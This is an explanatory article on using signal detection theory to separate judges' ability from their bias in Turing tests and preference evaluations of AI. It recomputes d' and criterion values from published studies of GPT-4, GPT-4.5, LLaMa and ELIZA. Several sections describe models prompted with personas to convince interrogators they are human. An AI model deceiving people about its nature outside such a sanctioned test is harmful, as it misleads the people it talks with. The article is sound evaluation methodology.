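# Separating judge bias from machine ability in human-likeness and human-preference evaluations

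## How can a verdict be split into ability and bias?

Developers and researchers often evaluate an AI system by asking people about its output, usually with one of two questions. In a test of human-likeness, people read a text or hold a conversation and say whether a human or a machine wrote it. In a test of human preference, people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Some studies cover both, such as *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), whose 19 annotators were all native speakers who research language models. In both kinds of test, the judge is the person (or model) who gives the verdict.

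The best-known test of human-likeness is the Turing test. The mathematician Alan Turing described more than one version, according to the test's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. In the three-party version, from 1950, an interrogator converses with a hidden person and a hidden computer at the same time and must say which is which. In the two-party version, from 1952, each member of a jury questions a single hidden player. The hidden player, whether person or machine, is called the witness. Reports of such tests usually lead with the pass rate, the share of verdicts on a machine that are "human".

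Turing saw a weakness in the jury version. Jurors who feared the embarrassment of being fooled might answer "machine" every time "without proper consideration". Such a jury would fail every machine, however well it wrote, and every person too. The opposite bias is equally harmful, because a judge who answers "human" nearly every time will pass a very poor machine.

Such a habit is hard to spot from one percentage. In an invented example, three judges each hold separate conversations with 100 people and 100 machines.

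| Judge | People judged human | Machines judged human (pass rate) | All verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | 30% | 80% |
| Ben | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Clara | 99% | 90% | 54.5% |

Anna and Ben recognise people equally well, but Ben's answers do not depend on whether a person or a machine is writing. Ben and Clara produce the same pass rate, and their overall accuracy is within five points. But Clara says "machine" only 11 times in 200 conversations and is right in 10 of them, while Ben says it 20 times and is right in 10. Clara can tell people from machines to some degree, but her strong leaning towards "human" hides this ability.

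Signal detection theory is the standard method for separating ability from bias. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* traces it to papers from 1954, and traces those papers to the engineering of signals that pass through noisy channels. Green and Swets wrote the classic text in 1966, and Macmillan and Creelman wrote the practical guide, *Detection Theory*, in 1991. Medicine had much the same problem as the Turing test. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) recounts that in 1949 a president of the Radiological Society of North America remarked that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. They did so partly because some radiologists needed less evidence than others before they reported a disease.

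### The evidence scale and the criterion

In a two-party test, the witness might make a typo, tell a joke, and answer one question oddly and another very fluently. On this theory, the judge combines all of it into a single number, the strength of the evidence that the witness is human. People produce higher values than machines on average, but the values vary a lot because some people write stiffly, some machine replies are loose and funny, and the judge's attention varies. If we plot how often each value occurs, we get two overlapping bell curves, with the machines' curve to the left of the people's.

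Where the curves overlap, no rule can avoid mistakes. The judge has to settle on some point and say "human" whenever the evidence lies above it. That point is the criterion. Every verdict then has one of four outcomes:

| | Judge says "human" | Judge says "machine" |
|---|---|---|
| Witness is a person | Hit | Miss |
| Witness is a machine | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of people the judge calls human, which equals the part of the people's curve above the criterion. The false-alarm rate is the share of machines the judge calls human, which equals the part of the machines' curve above the criterion. In a Turing test, the false-alarm rate is the pass rate. The other two cells add no information, because misses are the remaining people and correct rejections are the remaining machines.

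Both rates rise when the judge lowers the criterion and fall when the judge raises it. Turing's embarrassed juror has raised it so far that no witness reaches it. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that hits can increase while false alarms decrease only if the curves overlap less. So the distance between the curves measures how well this judge can tell these people from these machines, and the position of the criterion measures how readily the judge says "human".

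The second quantity is usually called "bias", but it isn't necessarily a fault. Landy gives the example of airport baggage screeners, for whom a false alarm means a second look at a suitcase and a miss could mean the loss of an aircraft. They have good reason to raise the alarm on weak evidence. Likewise, a judge who expects to meet mostly people has good reason to say "human" on weak evidence.

### Calculating d' and c

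We cannot observe the curves, but if they are normal and equally wide, we can calculate both quantities from the two observed rates.

The calculation uses one function, z, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The value z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with a proportion p of the area under the curve to its left. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. In Excel the function is NORM.S.INV.

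Sensitivity, which researchers write as d' and pronounce "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The criterion, c, is the distance of the judge's cut-off from the neutral point halfway between the two centres:

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

A negative c means the cut-off lies to the left of the neutral point and the judge leans towards "human", while a positive c means the judge leans towards "machine".

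Landy works through an example with 60 trials of each kind, which we can read as 60 people and 60 machines. The judge labels 47 of the people and 21 of the machines "human", so the hit rate is 47/60 = 0.783 and the false-alarm rate is 21/60 = 0.35. The corresponding z values are 0.784 and −0.385, which give d' = 0.784 + 0.385 = 1.17 and c = −(0.784 − 0.385)/2 = −0.20.

You can read the same figures off the picture. Since 35% of the machines lie above the cut-off, it is 0.385 standard deviations above the machines' centre. Since 78.3% of the people lie above it, it is 0.784 below the people's centre. The two distances add up to 1.17. The point halfway between the two centres is 0.585 above the machines' centre, and the cut-off is 0.20 below that point.

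For the three invented judges, the formulas give Anna a d' of 1.81 and a c of −0.38, Ben a d' of 0 and a c of −1.28, and Clara a d' of 1.04 and a c of −1.80. With a neutral criterion, Clara would get about 70% of verdicts right instead of 54.5%.

Percent correct can mislead about ability because it also depends on bias. Georgeson, in *Sensitivity and Bias*, compares imaginary doctors with an imaginary tumour-detecting machine. Both are right 80% of the time, but the doctors have a sensitivity (d') of 1.68 and the machine has a d' of 2.36. The machine is also much readier to report a tumour. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on signal detection theory describes two people who both have a d' of about 2, but one scores 84% and the other 74%.

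In a two-party test, an unbiased judge is right 50% of the time with a d' of 0, 69% with a d' of 1 and 84% with a d' of 2. A d' below zero means that the judge says "human" more often for machines than for people. That can happen by chance in a small sample, or because the judge notices a real difference between people and machines but misreads which is which.

Rates of exactly 0 or 1 are a problem because they make z infinite. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the most common correction changes only these extreme rates. With n trials of a kind, a rate of 0 becomes 0.5/n and a rate of 1 becomes (n − 0.5)/n. The log-linear correction instead adjusts every rate, adding 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of trials of each kind. In Landy's example, this lowers d' only from 1.17 to 1.15, but the choice of correction matters much more when there are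 few trials. In *Replacing the Orchestra?* (2016), Kopiez, Wolf and colleagues played listeners ten excerpts of a live orchestra and ten computer-made imitations. A listener who made no mistakes would get a d' of 3.92 under their correction and 3.38 under the log-linear one. Very high values of d' therefore depend a good deal on the correction and the number of trials.

Published values of c need some care because studies code the answers differently. Here "human" is the positive answer, so a hit is a person judged human. Kopiez and colleagues instead count a correctly identified computer version as a hit. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) and *Represented but misread* (2026) also treat AI as the signal. Swapping the labels turns the hit rate into one minus the false-alarm rate, and the false-alarm rate into one minus the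 hit rate. Because z(1 − p) = −z(p), d' stays the same and c changes sign. For example, a positive c in *Represented but misread* means a leaning towards "Mensch" (German for "human") and becomes a negative c here.

Published values of c can also differ in zero point or sign. Landy measures the criterion from the centre of the noise curve (here, the machines' curve) and so reports 0.385 for the example above, where the formula used here gives −0.20. Stanislaw and Todorov note that some authors drop the minus sign. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses both sign conventions in one entry. Its text gives a person who leans towards "yes" a c of −1, but its printed formula lacks the minus sign and would give +1. Recomputing c from the two rates is safer than trusting a published sign.

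### When the judge compares two

In a three-party test, the judge compares two witnesses and picks the one who seems more human, so the judge does not have to decide how much evidence is enough. Psychologists call this a two-alternative forced choice. A vote for the better of two answers has the same form, but the judge compares quality instead of humanness.

Comparing is easier than judging one witness alone, and the theory predicts by how much. Put the machines' centre at 0 and the people's centre at d', with a standard deviation of 1 for each. The judge is right whenever the person's value exceeds the machine's, that is, whenever the difference between them is above zero. On average that difference is d'. Its variance is 1 + 1 = 2, because the variances of independent quantities add up, and so its standard deviation is √2. The chance of a right answer is therefore the share of a standard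 bell curve that lies below d'/√2. Solving for d' gives

d' = √2 · z(proportion correct)

A judge who picks the person 76% of the time in a three-party test has a d' of 1.41 × 0.71, or 1.0. In a two-party test, the same judge, if unbiased, would be right only 69% of the time, so percentages from the two formats are not comparable until converted. Turing predicted that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. A 70% chance corresponds to a d' of 0.74 in a three-party test but 1.05 in a two-party test with an unbiased judge.

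The right formula depends on how many witnesses the judge sees at once, not on the answer options. Georgeson warns that researchers often mistake single-stimulus experiments for forced choices because the participant has to choose between two words. Kopiez and colleagues, for example, planned their sample size for a "2-alternative forced-choice setting", though their listeners heard one excerpt at a time and answered "computer" or "orchestra". Their analysis does use the right formula. The listeners were right 72.5% of the time, which for an unbiased listener means a d' of about 1.20. The forced-choice formula would have given 0.85.

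Some papers calculate d' for forced choices as the plain difference of the two z values, without dividing by √2 as Georgeson does. One is *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), in which Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues showed 3,824 people a short story and two answers to a question about it, one by a person and one by OpenAI's GPT-4 or GPT-5. Each participant gave one verdict. For people who had to pick the human answer, the paper reports a d' of 1.10 against GPT-4 and 0.27 against GPT-5. On the scale of a two-party test, these become 0.78 and 0.19. Comparisons within the study are still valid because every value is too large by the same factor, but a comparison with a two-party test would overstate the d' of the study's judges by 41%.

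The d' values in the same study also have a ceiling. Zhao and colleagues calculated d' separately for each pair of answers, from four verdicts in each order. Even if all eight verdicts are right, the log-linear correction sets the hit rate at 0.9 and the false-alarm rate at 0.1, so d' cannot exceed 2.56 (1.81 after conversion). GPT-5 as a judge reached about 2.0 to 2.1 before conversion, close enough to the limit that its true sensitivity may well be higher.

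A forced choice has a criterion too. The judge cannot lean towards "human", since one witness is always the person, but can lean towards whichever witness comes first, which is called position bias. To measure it, we take "first" as the positive answer. The hit rate is then how often the judge says "first" when the right answer is first, and the false-alarm rate is how often the judge says "first" when the right answer is second. The formula for c is the same as before, and a negative value means the judge leans towards the first position.

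The human judges of Zhao and colleagues showed no systematic position bias. GPT-4 did. When it had to pick out the AI's answer, it had a c of −0.715 and an unconverted d' of 0.79. A single judge with those values would say "first" in about 87% of cases when the AI's answer came first, and still in 63% when it came second. Such a judge is right 62% of the time, and the short formula would turn that into a d' of 0.43. Both rates together give the correct value:

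d' = [z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)] / √2

Here that is 0.56. So showing each pair in both orders, as the study did, keeps position bias from favouring one author over the other, but the bias still lowers the percentage of correct answers. The short formula is safe only when the judge has no preference between positions. Brady, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring memory is harder than you think*, recommend checking for such a preference after every forced-choice experiment. They cite eye-tracking work in which participants sometimes answered without looking at every option.

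The √2 factor is a prediction of the model, and it does not always hold. Langley (2006), in *d' is not appropriate for contrasting yes-no and forced-choice recognition*, notes that signal-detection experiments confirm it, but that it sometimes fails when people must discriminate between two kinds of stimulus. Telling people from machines is a discrimination task of this kind. A converted d' is good enough for a rough comparison of two studies, but small differences between formats should probably be given little weight.

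### What the model assumes

The basic model assumes that the judge's evidence can be placed on one scale, that it follows a normal curve for both people and machines, and that the two curves are equally wide. A judge who says "machine" as soon as they see a telltale phrase, and weighs other evidence only if the phrase is absent, does not really fit the first assumption. The assumption of equal width is also doubtful in many Turing tests, because the human witnesses are many different people, who would probably vary more than a single model with a single set of instructions.

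A single pair of rates cannot show whether the model's assumptions hold, as Stanislaw and Todorov point out. The model turns two rates into two numbers, d' and the criterion, so it fits every result perfectly. Brady and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary people taking a memory test of 1,000 old and 1,000 new pictures. Tim says "old" to 900 of the old pictures and 500 of the new ones, while John says it to 800 and 150. That gives Tim a d' of 1.28 and John 1.88, so John seems to have the better memory. But when Tim becomes as cautious as John, with no change in his memory, his figures become 850 and 100. He now recognizes more old pictures than John and makes fewer false alarms, and his d' is 2.32. The two curves do not have the shape that the formula requires, so d' changes with the criterion, which it is not supposed to do. Confidence ratings can expose such cases because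 they trace a whole curve of hit and false-alarm rates.

The formulas also treat the criterion as fixed across all the verdicts in a rate, but criteria drift within one person and differ between people. If two judges both have a d' of 2, one with a c of −1 and the other with a c of +1, pooling their verdicts gives a d' of 1.28, well below the ability of either. Many two-party tests collect only a few verdicts from each judge, so researchers have little choice but to pool them, and the d' they report is likely to be too low.

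A more direct check is to move the criterion on purpose and see whether d' stays the same. *Represented but misread* tested this with language models as the judges. Some runs reversed the order of the two answer options, and others added a sentence to the prompt stating that 20, 50 or 80% of the texts came from AI. Neither manipulation changes the texts, so if the theory describes these judges, c should shift and d' should not.

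## How much does a Turing test pass rate depend on how readily judges say "human"?

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, have run several Turing tests of language models and published enough detail for others to recalculate the results. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a two-party test with 402 interrogators recruited through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Each interrogator had one text conversation of up to five minutes with a randomly assigned witness: another person, OpenAI's GPT-4, its older GPT-3.5, or ELIZA. The interrogator then gave one verdict on whether the witness was human.

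ELIZA is a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's own words into questions. Jones and Bergen included it as a check. If interrogators cannot spot even ELIZA, they are probably guessing or not paying attention, and a high pass rate for GPT-4 would be weak evidence of its ability.

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both received a long prompt describing a young, slightly sassy person who types in lowercase, misspells words, is bad at maths and doesn't take the game very seriously. The prompt also included recent news, and the software delayed each reply to imitate the time a person takes to read and type. The human witnesses only had to convince the interrogator that they were human.

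| Witness | Games | Judged human | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 101 | 67% | | |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 54% | 0.34 | −0.27 |
| GPT-3.5 | 101 | 50% | 0.44 | −0.22 |
| ELIZA | 100 | 22% | 1.21 | +0.17 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages. GPT-4's d' of 0.34 is small. An unbiased judge with that sensitivity, shown equal numbers of people and GPT-4s, would be right 57% of the time, compared with 73% at ELIZA's higher d'.

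With about 100 games per witness, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's d' runs from roughly 0 to 0.7, so the true value may not be above zero. Jones and Bergen report that people passed significantly more often than GPT-4 (p = 0.017), but a simple comparison of the two published percentages gives a p of about 0.05. They use "cannot distinguish" for a different result, that GPT-4's 54% pass rate did not differ significantly from 50%.

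The witness was a machine in 301 of the 402 games (75%). The instructions told interrogators that they would meet either a human or an AI, chosen at random, but didn't give the proportions. Interrogators answered "human" in about 48% of all games, nearly twice the share of games that had a human witness.

### Why c differs between machines

Judges were randomly assigned to witnesses, and nobody knew the assignments in advance, so the four groups of judges should have started with the same criterion on average. The difference in c between GPT-4 (−0.27) and ELIZA (+0.17) therefore probably doesn't mean that judges started out leaning towards "human" with GPT-4 and towards "machine" with ELIZA.

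What changes is the zero point. Since 67% of people passed, the cut-off lies 0.44 standard deviations below the people's centre. GPT-4's centre lies 0.34 below the people's centre, which puts the neutral point halfway between them, at 0.17 below. The cut-off is 0.27 lower still, so c is −0.27. ELIZA's centre lies 1.21 below the people's, so the neutral point moves down to 0.61 below, and the same cut-off is now 0.17 above it. In general,

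c = d'/2 − z(hit rate)

If the human pass rate (the hit rate) stays the same, c is always higher for a machine that is easier to spot. So when a study tests several machines against the same people, the human pass rate is a better guide than c to how readily judges say "human".

In an earlier public test, the direction of the judges' measured bias depends on which machine is used to calculate it. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, recruited players through social media and analysed 4,730 two-party games, 793 of them with human witnesses. People passed 66% of the time, GPT-4 with its best prompt 49.7% and ELIZA 22%, which gives a d' of 0.42 for GPT-4 and 1.18 for ELIZA. Jones and Bergen write that the participants had a general bias towards "AI". With ELIZA as the machine, c is +0.18, which is a bias towards "AI", but with the best GPT-4 prompt it is −0.20, which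 is a bias towards "human".

The same test shows a problem with percent correct. About five in six witnesses were machines, so a judge who always answered "AI" would have been right in 83% of games. Players who said they knew more about language models were more accurate (p = 0.012). When Jones and Bergen repeated the analysis using each player's d' instead of accuracy, they found no significant effect of any personal characteristic (all p > 0.1). They code "AI" as the positive answer, but d' would be the same if they coded "human" as positive.

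So the knowledgeable players may have been more suspicious but no better at telling machines from people. The d' analysis is weak evidence for this because 47% of participants played only one game, and a person's sensitivity can hardly be estimated from one verdict. There is stronger evidence that players who had completed more games were more perceptive, since they judged both machines and people more accurately, and a shift in the criterion cannot improve both.

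### The same ability with a different leaning

If the 2024 judges had been just as able to tell GPT-4 from people but more or less willing to say "human", GPT-4's pass rate would have changed, but its z value would still have been 0.34 below people's. If people had passed 50% of the time, their z value would have been 0 and GPT-4's −0.34, a pass rate of 37%. If people had passed 84% of the time, their z value would have been 0.99 and GPT-4's 0.65, a pass rate of 74%.

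| People judged human | GPT-4 judged human (d' = 0.34) | ELIZA judged human (d' = 1.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 19% | 4% |
| 50% | 37% | 11% |
| 67% (observed) | 54% | 22% |
| 84% | 74% | 41% |
| 95% | 90% | 67% |

A newspaper could report the second row as a clear failure for GPT-4 and the fourth as a clear success, even though the machine is the same and the judges are equally able to tell humans from machines. ELIZA's pass rate in the last row is higher than GPT-4's in the actual test.

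The calculation assumes the basic model's equal-width bell curves, and the extreme rows depend most on that assumption. It also treats the human pass rate as a measure of the judges' leaning alone, although the witnesses' behavior affects it too. In the 2023 test, some human witnesses pretended to be machines for fun, which lowers both the human pass rate and d' even if the judges' criterion doesn't change.

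### What fixed pass marks leave out

Turing predicted that judges would make the right identification at most 70% of the time, and later writers turned this into a pass mark of 30%. That mark helped make the chatbot Eugene Goostman famous in 2014, when it played a 13-year-old boy and convinced 33% of the judges at a Royal Society event that it was human. Jones and Bergen (2024) call the 30% mark arbitrary and doubt that Turing meant it as a definition of success.

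They prefer 50%, arguing that interrogators are then no better than chance at identifying machines. In a two-party test, however, 50% reflects chance only if judges also call 50% of people human. Judges who cannot tell machines from people will pass both at the same rate, whether that is 30% or 90%.

With the d' values from the 2024 test, GPT-4 reaches a 50% pass rate if judges call at least 63% of people human. The judges in that test called 67% of people human, so slightly stricter judges would have put GPT-4 below 50%. ELIZA would reach 30% with judges who call 75% of people human, and 50% with judges who call 89% human.

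The ELIZA check solves only part of this problem. Jones and Bergen count GPT-4 as having passed because ELIZA's pass rate was significantly below 50% and GPT-4's was not. This rules out judges who guess at random, since they would not have caught ELIZA so often. But ELIZA's pass rate also depends on the criterion, so very lenient judges would fail the check even if their d' for ELIZA were still 1.21.

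ELIZA has another weakness as a baseline. In the 2023 test, it passed more often than GPT-3.5 did with any prompt. Some interrogators noticed that ELIZA was odd but wrongly concluded that it was human, reasoning that it was "too bad" to be a current AI.

Jones and Bergen (2023) discuss a stricter pass criterion, under which judges must call the machine human as often as they call people human. This means a d' of zero, and it removes the judges' overall tendency to say "human" from the comparison. Jones and Bergen worry that the criterion may be unfair, because the machine has to deceive while people need only be honest. Turing's original description avoids this by having a man and a machine both pretend to be women. But then the interrogator may not realise that some witnesses are machines, and may question them less sharply.

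### Two older tests with a human pass rate

The first Loebner Prize contest, held at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991, shows how lenient a 50% pass mark can be. Shieber, who was a referee, describes it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). Ten members of the public each talked to six programs and two people, spending about seven minutes with each. They ranked all eight from least to most human and drew a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were people.

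Five of the ten judges classified the winning program as human. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", which made its non sequiturs look intentional. Three judges mistook one of the people, Cynthia Clay, for a computer, at least one because she knew too much about Shakespeare.

The winner therefore scored 50%, with techniques much like ELIZA's. If the three mistakes about Clay were the only mistakes about people, the human pass rate was 17 out of 20, or 85%, and the winner's d' was about 1.0. Judges said "human" in only 8 of 60 cases across all six programs, which gives a d' of about 2.1 with the same human pass rate. Shieber also quotes the organiser, Robert Epstein, who counted two judges who mistook a person for a computer.

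These numbers are very small, and the rules distorted them. The organisers forbade "trickery or guile", which ruled out many of the questions that would have exposed a program. They had also told judges that at least two witnesses were human, and equipment failures then left exactly two human witnesses. A judge who labelled one of them a machine therefore had to label at least one machine human to follow the instructions.

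*Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest test, an online game in which over 1.5 million players had more than 10 million conversations in one month. Two players, or a player and a bot, chatted for two minutes in messages of up to 100 characters, with 20 seconds to write each one. The bots ran on several language models and had many personas. Players were right 73% of the time when the partner was human and 60% when it was a bot.

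Jannai and colleagues understate the players' ability when they describe the 60% of bots caught as "not much higher than chance". Someone who couldn't tell bots from humans but said "human" 73% of the time would catch only 27% of the bots. The actual players had a d' of 0.87 and a c of −0.18.

The players' d' would probably have been higher if some of them had not pretended to be bots, which made real people harder to recognise. Players also took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human, but the designers had told some bots to make them. In about 26,000 conversations where someone commented on spelling, players correctly identified only 54.7% of the bots.

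In their 2023 test, Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4 one of the game's published prompts, and it passed 21% of the time, compared with 40% for the bots in the game. The game's players were a little readier to say "human" (people passed 73% of the time in the game and 66% in the test), but at a constant d' that difference would raise GPT-4's pass rate only from 21% to 27%, so most of the gap must have other causes. Jones and Bergen gave interrogators five minutes instead of two, the game mixed many bots, and the 21% comes from only 43 games.

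Human pass rates in these tests range from 66% to about 85%. Across that range, a machine with the d' of GPT-4 in the 2024 test would pass between 53% and 76% of the time.

### From 54% to 77% in one year

Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) added a second test in the published version of the 2024 paper, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. They gave the same persona prompt to GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, and recruited undergraduates as judges. GPT-4o passed 77% of the time, and people passed 71% of the time.

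More lenient judges account for about 4 points of the 23-point rise from GPT-4's 54% pass rate. If d' had stayed at 0.34 while the human pass rate rose from 67% to 71%, the machine's pass rate would have risen to about 58%. The rest of the rise reflects a fall in d' from 0.34 to −0.19. The newer model is an obvious explanation for that fall, though the judges and human witnesses were also new.

Rathi, Bergen and Jones report in *Judging the Judges* that this student test had 111 participants and 616 games, 395 of them (64%) with machines. Another 50 students then each read 50 of the transcripts and judged whether the witnesses were human. They judged GPT-4o with the persona prompt to be human 84% of the time, the real people 73% and ELIZA 12%. That gives a d' of −0.38 for GPT-4o and 1.79 for ELIZA.

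The readers and the interrogators judged real people to be human at nearly the same rate, 73% and 71%, so a difference in how readily they say "human" can explain little of GPT-4o's higher pass rate among readers. If d' stayed at −0.19, the readers' slightly greater leniency would raise GPT-4o's pass rate from 77% to only about 79%.

### The three-party test

When a judge must pick the human from a pair, a general tendency to say "human" cannot raise the machine's pass rate. Jones and Bergen first reported such a test in a 2025 preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. The version published in the journal PNAS in May 2026, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, added a longer replication.

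The main test had 126 psychology students from UC San Diego and 158 Prolific workers. Each played eight games, four as interrogator and four as human witness. The interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then judged which one was human. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained.

The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B and, again as a check, ELIZA. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa played with and without a persona. The new persona was a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose it after an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models. The prompt without a persona still included an instruction to convince the interrogator that the model was human, along with the same kind of background information.

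Overall, judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person in 73% of games. LLaMa won 56% of its games with the persona and 38% without it. GPT-4.5 without the persona won 36%, ELIZA 23% and GPT-4o 21%. The d' values below use the forced-choice formula, and a negative value means that judges picked the machine more often than the person.

| Machine | Win rate with students | d' with students | Win rate with Prolific workers | d' with Prolific workers |
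|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | −0.71 | 76% | −0.98 |
| LLaMa, persona | 45% | +0.16 | 65% | −0.54 |
| LLaMa, no persona | 26% | +0.89 | 47% | +0.10 |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | +0.84 | 42% | +0.28 |
| ELIZA | 18% | +1.28 | 27% | +0.85 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | +1.37 | 25% | +0.94 |

For both groups together, d' is −0.86 for GPT-4.5 with the persona and +1.03 for ELIZA. Judges who cannot tell the two witnesses apart will pick the machine half the time, however lenient they are, so 50% is a meaningful benchmark here. However, a result near 50% is not enough to show that the witnesses are indistinguishable. Position bias could still make the d' values too close to zero.

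Without the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 had an overall d' of +0.53, so the prompt alone changed d' by about 1.4. That is more than the difference of 0.87 between ELIZA and GPT-4 in the 2024 test. These results therefore apply to GPT-4.5 with a particular prompt, and it makes little sense to say that the model itself passes or fails.

The conversion to d' also reverses the ranking of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 did better, even though its 73% in the three-party test is lower than GPT-4o's 77% in the two-party test. GPT-4o's d' of −0.19 corresponds to a win rate of only about 55% in a three-party test. GPT-4.5's d' of −0.86 would give a pass rate of about 92% in a two-party test with judges who call 71% of people human. The √2 in the conversion is only approximately right here, but the gap between the two models is large enough that GPT-4.5 would still be ahead if the conversion were considerably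 off. GPT-4's 54% in the 2024 test corresponds to a win rate of about 41%.

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new Prolific participants and conversations that always lasted 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. In 396 games, GPT-5 with the persona had a win rate of 59% (d' = −0.33), LLaMa with the persona 56% (d' = −0.20) and ELIZA 17% (d' = +1.36).

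Jones and Bergen conclude that the models still pass, which is true by the 50% mark. But the longer conversations may have helped the judges somewhat. Among Prolific workers, d' rose from −0.54 to −0.20 for LLaMa and from +0.85 to +1.36 for ELIZA. Either change could be due to chance, though both are in the expected direction. Comparing the results for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 can't show whether the extra time helped, because the model changed along with the time limit.

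### Were the students better judges?

Students had a higher d' than Prolific workers for all six machines. For LLaMa with the persona, the difference was 0.70, too large to attribute to chance, and whether the machine beat people depended on which group judged. A general tendency to say "human" cannot explain this difference, because both groups took a three-party test.

The students may have been better judges, but much else differed between the two groups. Everyone played both roles, so students judged other students and Prolific workers judged other Prolific workers. The students were 21 years old on average and the Prolific workers 39. A persona based on a young internet user may therefore have stood out less beside a student than beside a Prolific worker, although it is hard to know which way that would push the verdicts.

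The prompts also differed. They gave the models facts that the human witnesses would know, such as the payment for the Prolific study or the current psychology courses at UC San Diego. Jones and Bergen suggest that students also had more common ground and could ask about the latest slang or lunch spots on campus.

The students' advantage over Prolific workers did not come only from choosing better questions. Students more often asked about logic and maths, and Prolific workers more often asked about emotions or tried to get the witness to say something taboo. But students did better with all but one of the strategies that Jones and Bergen compared.

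ELIZA is a partial control because it follows the same script for everyone. The d' for ELIZA was 0.43 higher with students, which differences in prompts can't explain. But the human witnesses also differed between the groups, and with only 60 games in one group and 73 in the other, the gap could be due to chance.

People who read transcripts of a Turing test judge the same witnesses as the original interrogators, so the two groups can be compared with the witnesses held constant. In the student study by Rathi and colleagues, readers were right 60% of the time and interrogators 64%, which was not a significant difference. The gap was 16.2 percentage points in an earlier study by the same group, where readers and interrogators came from different populations. Rathi and colleagues think the population of the judges may explain why the gap shrank. But both gaps are differences in percent correct,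 so they may partly reflect how readily each group said "human".

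## How far do expectations about the share of machines move verdicts?

The human pass rate shows how readily a group of judges says "human", but not why. One likely reason is the share of machines they expect to meet. Signal detection theory shows how far that expectation should move their criterion.

### The best criterion for a given expectation

Suppose a judge wants to be right as often as possible and has some belief about the base rate, the share of witnesses who are human. Measured from the neutral point, the people's centre is at d'/2 and the machines' centre at −d'/2. At a point x on this scale, the height of the people's curve divided by the height of the machines' curve is

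e^(d' · x)

This ratio is how many times as often a person produces evidence of that strength as a machine does. It is 1 at the neutral point and rises to the right.

The judge multiplies the ratio by the odds before the conversation, P(human)/P(machine), to get the odds after it. "Human" is the better answer when the result is above 1. Taking logarithms, this happens when d' · x is greater than ln(P(machine)/P(human)), so the best criterion is

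c = ln(P(machine)/P(human)) / d'

If a machine has a d' of 1, a judge who expects half the witnesses to be human should use a c of 0, and the machine passes 31% of the time. A judge who expects 80% to be human should use a c of ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, which raises the machine's pass rate to 81%. A judge who expects only 20% to be human should use a c of +1.39, which lowers the machine's pass rate to 3%. This last judge also calls only 19% of real people human.

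### Expectations matter most for the most human-like machines

The same expectation moves the criterion further when the machine is harder to spot, because d' is in the denominator. The table shows pass rates for judges who use the best criterion.

| d' | Judge expects 20% people | Judge expects 50% people | Judge expects 80% people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 7% | 15% |
| 2 | 5% | 16% | 38% |
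| 1 | 3% | 31% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 40% | 99% |

A suspicious judge and a trusting one differ by 13 percentage points on an easily spotted machine and by 99 points on the most human-like machine in the table. When the conversation contains little useful evidence, a judge can do no better than give the answer that was more likely beforehand.

In the column for the suspicious judge, the pass rate falls from 5% to 3% as d' drops from 2 to 1, even though the lower d' means the machine has improved. The judge has less to go on and so relies more on the expectation that most witnesses are machines. This assumes that judges know how hard the task is, which they probably don't when they first encounter a new model.

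The formula also works in reverse, since multiplying c by d' gives the log odds that an ideal judge with that criterion would have expected. In the 2024 two-party test by Jones and Bergen, the figures for GPT-4 (d' 0.34, c −0.27) correspond to an expectation of 52% people, and those for ELIZA (d' 1.21, c +0.17) to 45%. The interrogators therefore behaved roughly as if half the witnesses were human. This is a natural reading of their instructions, which gave no proportions, but only 25% of the witnesses were human.

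An ideal judge who knew the true mix of people, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and ELIZA would have called only about 4% of the people and 2% of the GPT-4s human. That judge would be right in 75% of games, no more often than someone who always answers "machine", while the actual interrogators were right in about 60%. So adding a sentence to the instructions that stated the mix could in theory have cut GPT-4's pass rate from 54% to 2%, without changing the model or anyone's ability to recognise it.

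### When one mistake is worse than the other

Judges may also care more about one error than the other. A teacher who accuses an honest student of using a chatbot does serious harm, and a bank clerk who trusts a machine posing as a customer may lose the customer's money. To include this, we weight each probability by the cost of the error that goes with it:

c = ln[(P(machine) × cost of trusting a machine) / (P(human) × cost of accusing a person)] / d'

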